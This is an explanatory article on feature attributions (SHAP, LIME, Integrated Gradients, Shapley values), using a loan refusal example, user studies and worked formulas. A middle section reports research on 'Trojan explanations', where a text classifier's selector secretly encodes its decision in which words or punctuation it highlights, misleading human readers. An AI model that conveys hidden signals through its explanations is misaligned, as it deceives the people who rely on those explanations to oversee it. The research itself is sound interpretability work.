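# What feature attributions measure, and what people take them to show

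## Feature attributions and the usual description of them

A feature attribution is a list of scores for one prediction of a machine learning model, with one score for each input the model used. People usually describe each score as a measure of how important that input was. They use attributions when they want to know why a model produced its output and the model is too complicated to read directly.

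A lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose risk score from the lender's model is 0.68, compared with an average of 0.30. Both figures come from a declined case in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law. The breakdown below is fictional but takes the usual form.

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | +0.17 |
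| Late payments in the past year | +0.12 |
| Accounts opened recently | +0.08 |
| Length of credit history | +0.05 |
| Mix of account types | −0.04 |

Features with positive scores raised the risk, and those with negative scores lowered it. The scores add up to 0.38, the difference between this applicant's risk and the average.

People nearly always describe feature attributions with the word "important" or a close relative. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the standard methods, as giving each feature "an importance value for a particular prediction". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrated their method, LIME, with a picture of a model that diagnoses flu, in which LIME highlights "the symptoms in the patient's history that led to the prediction". Software documentation uses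 similar language. In a college admissions example in AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, the scores help determine whether grades or test results were "the feature most responsible for the model's predictions". According to Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, the standard description is that the scores identify the features that are "important" to a decision.

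These phrases do not all make the same claim. "Led to" and "responsible" are causal, while "importance value" does not specify what kind of importance. A reader who sees only the caption cannot tell which claim is meant.

The reasons a lender gives a refused applicant can depend on feature attributions. US law requires lenders to state their "principal reasons" for turning someone down, but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), lenders that use complex models have increasingly shifted to Shapley values, the family of scores that includes SHAP.

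### Models, training and predictions

In this setting, a model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. Credit models mostly use features from credit bureau records, such as whether the applicant paid earlier debts on time, how much of the available credit is in use, and how long the accounts have existed. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and for a text, they are words or pieces of words. A prediction doesn't have to be about the future; it can be the probability that a photograph shows a cat.

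Inside the function sit the weights, the numbers that fix how the features combine. Nobody types them in. Training sets them, using past cases whose outcome is on record, here old loans and whether the borrower defaulted. In a neural network the weights normally start out as random numbers. The training program runs a batch of old loans through the network, compares each prediction with what really happened, and adds up the errors into a single figure, the loss. It then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* works through the arithmetic for a small case: with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, one pass through the data takes 20 rounds. Training often makes many passes. (Some credit models are collections of decision trees, where training fixes branching rules instead of weights. The rest of the account carries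 over.)

Before training begins, people decide how large a batch is, how far each nudge moves the weights, how many layers the network has and when to stop. Settings like these are called hyperparameters. A random number generator determines other things, such as the initial weights and the order in which the old loans come up. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Changing only the seed will generally produce different weights from the same data. Tree models also have random elements. FinRegLab mentions that developers often configure them to pick a random subset of the variables in the early rounds.

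The model prior is the set of tendencies a model has before it has processed any loans. These come from its architecture (the layout of the function), from how the initial weights are chosen, and from regularisation, a family of techniques that stop training from fitting the old cases too closely. The prior can matter a lot where the data are uninformative, though it may hardly matter where they are plentiful.

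The model's prediction is also separate from the lender's decision. A person at the lender chooses the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. In FinRegLab's example, where high scores mean low risk, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, refuses everyone below 600 and looks more closely at the rest. Lenders may also add fixed rules, such as refusing anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. A feature attribution covers only the model's output, so if the bankruptcy rule caused the refusal, the top-ranked feature is not the reason, even if the formula worked well.

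### One prediction or a whole dataset

The table above is a local attribution because it concerns one prediction for one applicant. A global attribution describes how the model uses features across a whole dataset. One common way to get a global figure is to compute local scores for many applicants and average their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs.

A feature's importance across a dataset can differ sharply from its score for one person. Late payments might be the top feature across all applicants and still get a score near zero for someone whose payment record is typical. Features can also matter locally without mattering globally, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in the LIME paper. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* therefore advises users to aggregate over a dataset before they draw conclusions about a model's overall behaviour.

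Readers easily confuse the two, because "what is the most important factor?" can sensibly be asked about either. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a design for a chat assistant that guides loan applicants through explanations, includes a chart titled "What affected your score". According to the assistant's instructions, the chart applies only to the selected applicant and does not represent importance across applicants. From here on, "attribution" means the local kind unless the text mentions a dataset.

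### From training data to reader

Between the old loans and the applicant's conclusion there are four steps.

1. Training data and training choices, including the seed, produce the weights.
2. The weights produce predictions, both for the applicant and for any other input that someone feeds in.
3. A formula applied to the model produces the scores.
4. A person reads the scores and concludes something.

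Hase and colleagues draw the first three steps as a causal diagram to ask which upstream factors should influence an explanation. This is useful because a factor that enters at one step can affect the next, and readers can't tell from the score which step it came from.

In the third step, many formulas change or remove part of the input and record how much the prediction changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes this strategy as common to a wide range of methods. The refused applicant's scores therefore depend partly on the model's outputs for people who do not exist, such as someone with the same history but a different level of credit use, or no entry for it.

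Someone also has to choose a baseline, the reference point the applicant is compared with. AWS's *Model Explainability*, part of the documentation for a service now closed to new customers, explains that when people ask why something happened, such as a loan being rejected, they usually mean why it happened instead of what they expected. The baseline represents what they expected. More than one baseline can be reasonable. The lender could compare the applicant with the average of everyone who applied, or with people it approved, and the ranking of features may differ. FinRegLab notes that US guidance describes two possible benchmarks for credit scoring systems and permits other methods that give substantially similar results.

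Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the main families of methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this sort. They recommend that people publish the assumptions together with the scores, though a letter of refusal is unlikely to have room for both.

In lending, the fourth step has an extra stage. The scores are signed numbers computed against a particular baseline, but the applicant often sees only a notice that gives reasons in short phrases. To write it, lenders may first merge related features, so that late payments now and late payments over the last six months become "recent delinquencies". They then put the result into everyday language and normally list no more than four or five reasons, because regulators worry about overloading people. The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

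### Two senses of "what the model has learned"

People often hope the scores will show "what a model has learned." That phrase has two meanings, and much confusion about attributions comes from failing to distinguish them.

In the first sense, the model has learned everything that its final weights determine, called here the trained function. This function has an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, a credit model will return a number for a 19-year-old with forty years of credit history. Such a case is called an out-of-distribution input because it does not come from the distribution of cases on which the model trained.

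In the second sense, the model has learned only the part of the trained function that the data determined. If its risk score rises with credit use because heavy credit use went with default in thousands of old loans, then the data determined that pattern. But no old loan determined the number for the impossible 19-year-old, so it depended heavily on the random seed, the model prior and the hyperparameters.

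Every output depends on both the data and the set-up, in varying degrees. Retraining with a new seed gives a partial check. If changing only the seed changes an output, the data did not determine that output. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because both runs share the same model prior, which could be the reason it did not change.

Suppose the formula got the 0.17 for credit use by replacing the applicant's real figure with a blank, and no loan in the training data had a blank there. The score is true in the first sense, because the trained function does return a number 0.17 lower for the blank. But it is misleading in the second sense. A reader will think the model learned the 0.17 from past loans, when no past loan determined the output for the blank, which is half of the comparison.

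Documentation can switch between the two senses within a few lines. According to Google Cloud's page on limitations, attributions reveal only "the patterns the model found in the data", which is the second sense. The same paragraph then says that an attribution shows only whether the model is using a feature in its predictions, which is the first. The two statements may mean much the same thing for ordinary inputs, but they differ for the blank.

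Neither sense is about how the world works. Credit use could get a high score because the model relies on it heavily, even if paying down a card would do nothing to make this borrower more reliable.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse the two, and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

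A convincing explanation can be wrong, mainly because readers check it against what they know about the subject instead of against the model. A loan officer who sees late payments near the top of the list will accept it, since late payments do tend to precede defaults. The officer would accept the same list if someone had written it without running the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation.

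They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so evidence that an explanation helps people is not evidence that it is faithful.

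An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, and this can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on those records would list the ID number among the reasons for its predictions. A doctor would find that implausible and so discover that something was wrong with the data.

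Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use indirect tests based on different assumptions.

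A faithful score describes what the model learned in the sense of the whole trained function, including outputs that depend more on the random seed than on any loan in the training data. The 0.17 from the blank could therefore be perfectly faithful and still mislead the applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, concluded from similar problems that faithfulness is not enough. Hase and colleagues apply Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" to feature attributions that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

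## What people take an attribution to show

The theory behind the phrase "socially misaligned" starts from how people explain one another's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social science that divides these explanations into two parts. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that produced the behaviour, and social attribution assigns the person an intention, described in terms of beliefs and goals. Someone who says "she drank the water because she was thirsty" is doing both.

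People see mental states in objects as well as in other people. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation system always puts "doctor" in the masculine may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, though it has no explicit beliefs.

Faithfulness concerns only the causal information in an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg say a faithful method has aligned faithfulness if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the explanation. An explanation is misaligned if it conveys causal information in one way and readers interpret it in another.

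Alignment therefore depends partly on readers, and it can vary with the task and with what they want the explanation for. A developer can change the model but has much less control over what readers assume, so the two researchers recommend working out what behaviour people expect and then constraining the model to behave that way.

### Models that select words and then predict

Their main evidence comes from a type of text classifier that looks like an ideal case for faithful explanation. One component, the selector, picks out some of the words in a text. A second component, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs the classification. The selected words, called a highlight, serve as the explanation. Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. (A highlight is cruder than a feature attribution, since each word is either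 in or out. Keeping only the top-scoring words turns an attribution into a highlight.)

A person who sees a few highlighted words in a film review will assume that the predictor used their meaning, but the training doesn't guarantee this. The selector and the predictor are usually both trained on the final task, so the selector can end up computing the class itself and signalling it through what it highlights. It might highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, or commas for one class and full stops for the other. The predictor could then use the position or the punctuation and ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a form the reader does not expect, though it still counts as faithful under the accepted definition.

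To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess the decisions of three existing systems from the positions the selector had highlighted, without seeing any of the words. For a system that Lei and colleagues designed in 2016, the classifier guessed correctly 59.7% of the time on SST-2, a set of film review sentences, where chance is 50%. It reached 69.1% on longer film reviews, where chance is also 50%, and 41.4% on AG News, which has four topics and a chance rate of 25%. On another dataset it barely beat chance (33.5% against 33.3%). For a system whose selector and predictor train separately, the highlighted positions revealed less about the decisions on the film reviews and the news.

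These results do not prove that any predictor used the pattern, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Chance is also an easy baseline to beat. In a second test, their classifier received only the text's length and counts of things like commas, dashes and capital letters. Using counts from the full AG News stories, it guessed the decision correctly 41.4% of the time, so superficial properties of a story help predict its topic, and the highlight pattern may partly reflect them. Full-text counts are therefore a better baseline than chance. Counts from the highlighted words gave better guesses than full-text counts in every case where the training worked, but only by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points.

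The other main failure is the dominant selector, where the highlight looks sensible but has little to do with the reason for the decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" was correlated with negative reviews in the training data, and the developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country as a reason. The selector could compute "negative" from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. A reader would blame the error on "disappointed", even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

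This failure seems harder to catch than the other because "disappointed" looks like the kind of word a classifier should use, whereas a highlight made of commas looks odd and may make a reader distrust it.

### Eight readings of a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could attach to a highlight. In most of them, the highlight serves as either a summary or evidence. A summary condenses the text without reference to any answer, and the decision comes afterwards. Evidence supports a decision that the model has already made, possibly using the whole text.

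| | Claim | Role it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words support the decision | Evidence |
| 2 | The selection came after the decision | Evidence |
| 3 | The words are enough to reach the decision | Evidence or summary |
| 4 | The selection did not depend on the decision | Summary |
| 5 | The selection came before the decision | Summary |
| 6 | The words contain all the information behind the decision | Summary |
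| 7 | The pattern alone is enough for the predictor | Neither |
| 8 | The words explain nothing | Neither |

Readers could reasonably believe any of the first six claims, but a model that selects features and then predicts from them can guarantee none of the six. The selection is supposed to come first, which rules out claims 1 and 2. But the selector may have made a hidden decision, which undermines claims 3 to 6 and makes the last two possible.

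The proposed remedy, predict-select-verify, has the predictor classify the full text first. The selector then picks out some words as the highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer for those words alone. This guarantees the first three claims. The highlight cannot have caused the decision, because the decision came first. Classifying the full text also avoids the loss of accuracy that often occurs when the predictor receives only part of it.

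The check is easy to pass, though. In a long, mixed product review that the model classes as positive, the single word "nice" would probably pass, and a reader learns little from it. Jacovi and Goldberg add a contrast, in which the user names a different answer and marks the words that seem to support it. If the model also gives that answer from those words alone, a search finds the smallest addition that brings back the original answer.

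In one example, a model misclassified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It classified the story correctly when given only the body of the article, but adding any one of three words from the headline made the classification wrong. This result is more useful to a developer than a list of important words because it shows where the error came from.

Feature attributions don't fit this scheme as neatly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody had worked out what part a heat map of scores plays in the chain of events leading to a decision. They suggest two ways to read one. A reader can keep only the top scores and treat them as a highlight, which supports claims 1 and 2 but not claim 3, or can treat the scores as comparisons of which of two words mattered more. Both proposals are about readers, but the experiments were all on models, and none asked people what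 a highlight seemed to mean.

### The expectation that a score shows what the model learned

Hase and colleagues apply the idea to feature attributions. They suggest that people expect a score to show how training taught the model to treat that feature as evidence for or against the decision. On this view, the refused applicant's +0.12 for late payments should mean that training on old loans led the model to count late payments against people. The score may depend on the data and the learning process, but it should not depend on the random seed or the model prior. The researchers argue that standard attributions violate this expectation because they rely on out-of-distribution inputs.

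Hase and colleagues stipulate this expectation for a typical person who has heard the standard description of attributions. They did not ask any readers, and they accept that different groups will read the scores somewhat differently. The expectation is still a sensible standard for the scores. An applicant who has never heard of random seeds would probably object if they learned that one had affected the stated reason for their refusal. But what people think when they look at a chart may differ from the standard they would endorse on reflection.

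*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides an explanation into evidence, which comes from the model, and interpretation, the meaning a person gives to that evidence. The number 0.17 beside credit use is evidence, and people could interpret it as the answer to at least five questions.

| Question | In the lender's case |
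|---|---|
| What did the model use? | Did credit use raise this applicant's risk score? |
| What would change the output? | Would the score fall if credit use fell? |
| What did the data teach the model? | Did the old loans lead the model to treat heavy credit use as risky? |
| What is true in the world? | Do people who use more of their credit default more often? |
| What should the person do? | Should the applicant pay down a card? |

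The answers can differ, and studies of readers give some idea of which questions people think a score answers.

### From what counted to what to change

*Explanation Navigator* reports interviews that covered several of these questions separately. The nine participants had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each studied a fictional applicant for a higher credit limit, to whom a small neural network had given an approval score of 31. Using a SHAP chart of the applicant's six features, they had to say which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given value had counted for or against the applicant, whether a higher value would raise or lower the score, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. The chart contains the answers to only the first two questions.

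All nine participants correctly read the numbers as importance and the negative signs as counting against the applicant. They rarely concluded that the chart left other questions unanswered. Four used the sign and size of a score to predict what would happen if the feature's value changed, and three used the sign to decide what the applicant should do. One participant reasoned that the features with negative scores must have low values, so the applicant needed to increase them.

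That inference can fail because a score compares the applicant's current value with a baseline, not with other values they might move to. Suppose a model gives its lowest risk to people who use about a fifth of their credit, and higher risk to those who use none or nearly all of it. An applicant who uses none gets a score that counts against them. Moving to a fifth would lower their predicted risk, but moving to nine-tenths could raise it, and the applicant can't tell this from the sign of the score.

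Supplying the missing information did not solve the problem. The same nine people also saw a chart of how the output changes as one feature varies, and a list of the smallest set of changes that would lead to a different result. Neither explanation measures importance, but all nine ranked the features by importance from the shape of the chart's curves, and seven assumed that the features in the list were the most important ones. When all three explanations appeared together, some participants used one to confirm their misreading of another.

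In an online follow-up with 316 people, a chat assistant did better by first explaining why the chart didn't contain the answer to the question, then offering an explanation that did. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the misreadings are, though the interviewers stopped recruiting because later participants added little new.

Specialists have similar trouble. Collaris and colleagues surveyed data scientists about their mental models of local feature importance, and the data scientists' expectations did not consistently match the methods' assumptions, according to the summary in *Explanation Navigator*. *Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*, Cursor's article about that research, blames the term "feature importance". That seems plausible, since "importance" fits all five questions equally well.

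### Predicting the model and understanding it

Many studies measure understanding with a task called forward simulation, in which participants see a case and its explanation and predict the model's hidden answer. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, used it to find out how people reason from attribution scores. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted a model's answers about cases with five features each, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. One version of the scores had plus and minus signs, and in another the researchers had set all the negative scores to zero.

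All the students who saw signed scores added up the bars, at least roughly. Students who saw unsigned scores used several strategies. Some remembered earlier cases that had similar values for the top features. Others guessed whether each score was positive or negative, then added them up. A few ignored the wine's feature values and looked for patterns in the scores. One student's rule was that if "vinegar taint" scored higher than alcohol, the answer was type 1. Such a rule can't work reliably, because a feature's score depends on its value. Some students gave up on the explanation and watched a few features they thought mattered.

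Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, after screening out 165 others who failed a comprehension check. Across three datasets, people who saw signed scores predicted the model's answers significantly better than people who saw no explanation, and marginally better than people who saw unsigned scores. The researchers fitted a computer model of each strategy to each person's answers to infer how that person had reasoned. The strategy that ignores the scores was the best match for 22% to 35% of sessions with unsigned scores, depending on the dataset.

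The success with signed scores is limited evidence that participants had learned about the model. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so participants could more or less get the answer by adding up the bars. The stronger evidence is that people who had practised with scores also did better than the others after the scores were removed, when they had to rely on something they had learned about the model.

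In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the adding-up problem. They showed 200 graduates wiggly curves with a heat map on top and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each curve. The "AI" was a rule the researchers had written, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was. A peak at a certain place meant class A, and a valley there meant class B. The heat map marked the place but not the class, and the rest of the curve contained peaks and valleys of similar size. Each participant got heat maps that overlapped the right place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and did 20 practice trials with feedback before the 20 that counted.

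| Overlap with the right place | Mean accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Readers were clearly less accurate with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. So faithfulness matters to readers, but small improvements may not help them, and below some level a further drop may do little more harm.

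The participants' descriptions of the rule are more relevant to what people learn from a score. Of the participants shown fully correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 of them could say what the AI was looking for, while nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without working out the rule, or known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

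People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although average accuracy at both levels was close to guessing. Baer and colleagues used a simple artificial task. In a real one, knowledge of the subject could help readers or mislead them further.

In these studies, lay readers treated signed scores as evidence for and against, which supports part of the expectation that Hase and colleagues describe. Whether readers also assume that the evidence comes from the data is untested, and none of the studies asked them whether chance elements of training should be able to affect a score.

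### Checking the model against the world

Data scientists often use attributions to check whether a model makes sense, which requires them to distinguish how the model behaves from how the world works. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well they do this. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in US census data from 1994. They gave eleven others a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, along with a tool for explaining it. Five had SHAP, and six had a model that let them plot the effect of one feature at a time.

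The researchers planted one problem by changing the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, as if missing ages had been filled in with the average. This made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. When asked about the relationship between age and income, four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. Three noticed that two education columns contained the same information, which can split the importance between them and make each look minor. Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under several names.

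The chart correctly showed the model's jump at age 38, but real incomes do not jump at that age, so a data scientist who accepted it as a finding about age and pay would have been wrong. People did much better when the question pointed them to the difference between the model and the world. Ten of the 11 identified the problem when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data.

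Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite standard tutorials. Many leaned towards deploying the model even though they had noticed something suspicious. They did so even when given manipulated explanations that made no sense, though more experienced participants did so less often.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, found much the same on a smaller scale. Weber altered a dataset of Californian house prices by replacing some of the income figures for expensive areas and swapping the labels of longitude and the number of households. Longitude had been one of the most important features and households one of the least. After the swap, the explanations showed latitude as very important and longitude as hardly important, which is implausible because location depends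 on both. Of 21 participants, two found a planted fault using SHAP and one using LIME. The participants still rated the explanations as plausible and had high confidence in the model. Two-thirds of them were computer science students, so experienced developers might do better.

### Expectations written into law

Legislators also have expectations of explanations, which combine several of the five questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits them, Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and lawyers disagree about its force. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities suggests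 telling people which categories of data went into a decision, why those categories are relevant, and how the resulting profile affected them. A category's relevance depends partly on facts about the world. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of high-risk systems. The duty of US lenders to state their principal reasons is narrower.

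*The explanation dialogues* showed SHAP charts to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. The researchers contacted about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people for about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of a bank's legal consultant and assessed explanations for two refused loans. The model had been right about one customer and wrong about the other. Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole and two of three kinds of explanation for the individual refusals.

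They found the global chart the least helpful, mainly because it had no information about the customer. One expert also wanted to know what data the model was trained on. Another suspected that the chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The chart described the model, but this expert read it as advice about what to do and knew enough about the subject to doubt it.

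Eight experts assessed the SHAP chart for the individual refusal, and about half found it clear. A small majority thought it gave too little information about the reasons for the decision, and most doubted that it would let a customer check whether the refusal was lawful and fair. They were evenly divided on whether it would help someone contest the decision. One thought customers could contest it even without understanding the explanation, because they would at least know where to inquire further. The experts' answers were similar whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

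## What the scores compute

The lender's +0.17 for credit use could have come from any of several formulas, and they don't all measure the same thing. A model with two inputs is enough to make them disagree. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure two warning signs on a loan application, each from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the model's risk output is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The output rises as the warning signs add up, until it reaches its maximum of 1. One sign at full strength is enough to reach that maximum. An applicant with both signs has the input (1, 1) and the output 1. Some formulas also need a baseline. The natural first choice is (0, 0), an applicant with neither sign, whose output is 0.

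### Small changes and single removals

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. The software that computes gradients for a network's weights during training can also compute them for its inputs, so one backward pass gives a score for every feature. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value.

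At (1, 1) the warning signs add up to 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. Lowering either feature to 0.99 doesn't change the output, so both get a gradient of 0. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) regard this as a serious flaw. Their example has a single input, and the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the input gets a score of 0, even though only that input could have moved the output away from 0.

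Single removal replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and subtracts the new output from the old one. Setting x₁ to 0 gives f(0, 1) = 1, the same as before, so x₁ scores 0, and so does x₂. Removing either warning sign alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. A lender that relied on single removals to find its reasons for refusing this applicant would therefore miss both warning signs.

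### LIME

LIME, the method from Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near the input with a much simpler formula. Lundberg and Lee describe the procedure, which has four steps.

1. The program recodes the input as a list of parts, each either on or off. Switching off a word deletes it. Switching off a patch of an image replaces it with an average of neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many variants of the input with different parts switched off, and runs the model on each.
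3. It gives each variant z a weight, π(z), which is larger for variants closer to the original.
4. It finds the weighted sum g that best fits the model's outputs. To do this it minimises the squared errors plus a penalty Ω for complexity: Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

The scores are the coefficients of g. They depend on what counts as "near", the number of variants and the penalty, all of which the user sets. LIME therefore has no single answer for the applicant at (1, 1) until the user chooses these settings. If the model's output bends sharply near the input, even the best weighted sum may fit it badly.

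### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with the flat spots. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the software takes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. In the example, the line passes through the points (α, α). The output rises until α reaches 0.5, so both features' gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 after it. Each gradient averages 0.5 and each feature moved by 1, so each feature scores 0.5.

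The case for the method rests on axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model. For example, if altering the top-scoring pixels lowers a model's output, the scores may be good, or the output may have dropped because the altered picture is unlike the model's training data.

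One of their axioms, completeness, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and the baseline output, which is why the scores in the lender's table add up to 0.38. They consider completeness especially desirable when people use the model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not only to pick the top category. Another axiom, linearity, requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. They also require a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output, and identical scores for two networks that compute the same function.

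Friedman had earlier proved that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, always satisfy these four requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only route that always treats interchangeable features equally.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. For attributions, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The program starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. Since the result depends on the order, it averages over every possible order. As a formula:

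scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the example, if x₁ switches first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and x₁ gets all the credit, because x₂ then adds nothing. In the other order x₂ gets all the credit, so each feature averages 0.5. The single-removal score is the term in this average for orders where feature i comes last.

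Lundberg and Lee also argue from axioms. They considered every method that explains a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of their axioms. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that a feature missing from the input gets a score of 0. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score does not fall.

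LIME usually sets its weights by a rule of thumb, and the resulting scores can break completeness or consistency. With one particular choice of weights, however, LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values, and a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP uses this result. Shapley values are also linear, because the formula only adds and subtracts outputs. The scores for a model that averages a hundred decision trees are therefore the averages of the trees' scores.

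Both sets of axioms sound reasonable, but each is used to prove that a different method is the only one that satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues considered methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, whereas Shapley values average over many paths. Their example is f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline at (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, which limits the output because it is the smaller value. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Both answers are complete and both methods are linear, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

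Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method is complete and linear, and gives 0 to features that have no effect, its scores must roughly equal the gradient multiplied by each feature's distance from the baseline. The possible gap grows with the model's curvature and is zero for a linear model, where all such methods agree exactly. The gap can be large for a function with a sharp bend, like min(1, x₁ + x₂), so the gradient at the input can give 0 where Integrated Gradients gives 0.5. They also cite an impossibility theorem that limits what a large positive score can prove under axioms like these.

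### Different questions and different baselines

| Method | Question the score answers | Scores at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this feature changed slightly? | 0 and 0 |
| Single removal | How much would the output change if this feature alone had its baseline value? | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | What is this feature's coefficient in the weighted sum that best imitates the model nearby? | Depends on the settings |
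| Integrated Gradients | On a straight line from the baseline, how much of the change in output comes through this feature? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Over all orders, how much does the output change on average when this feature takes its actual value? | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All of these scores are correct, and which ones an applicant needs depends on what they want to know. The single removals show that fixing only one problem would not help at all, and the scores of 0.5 show what separates the applicant from someone with a clean record.

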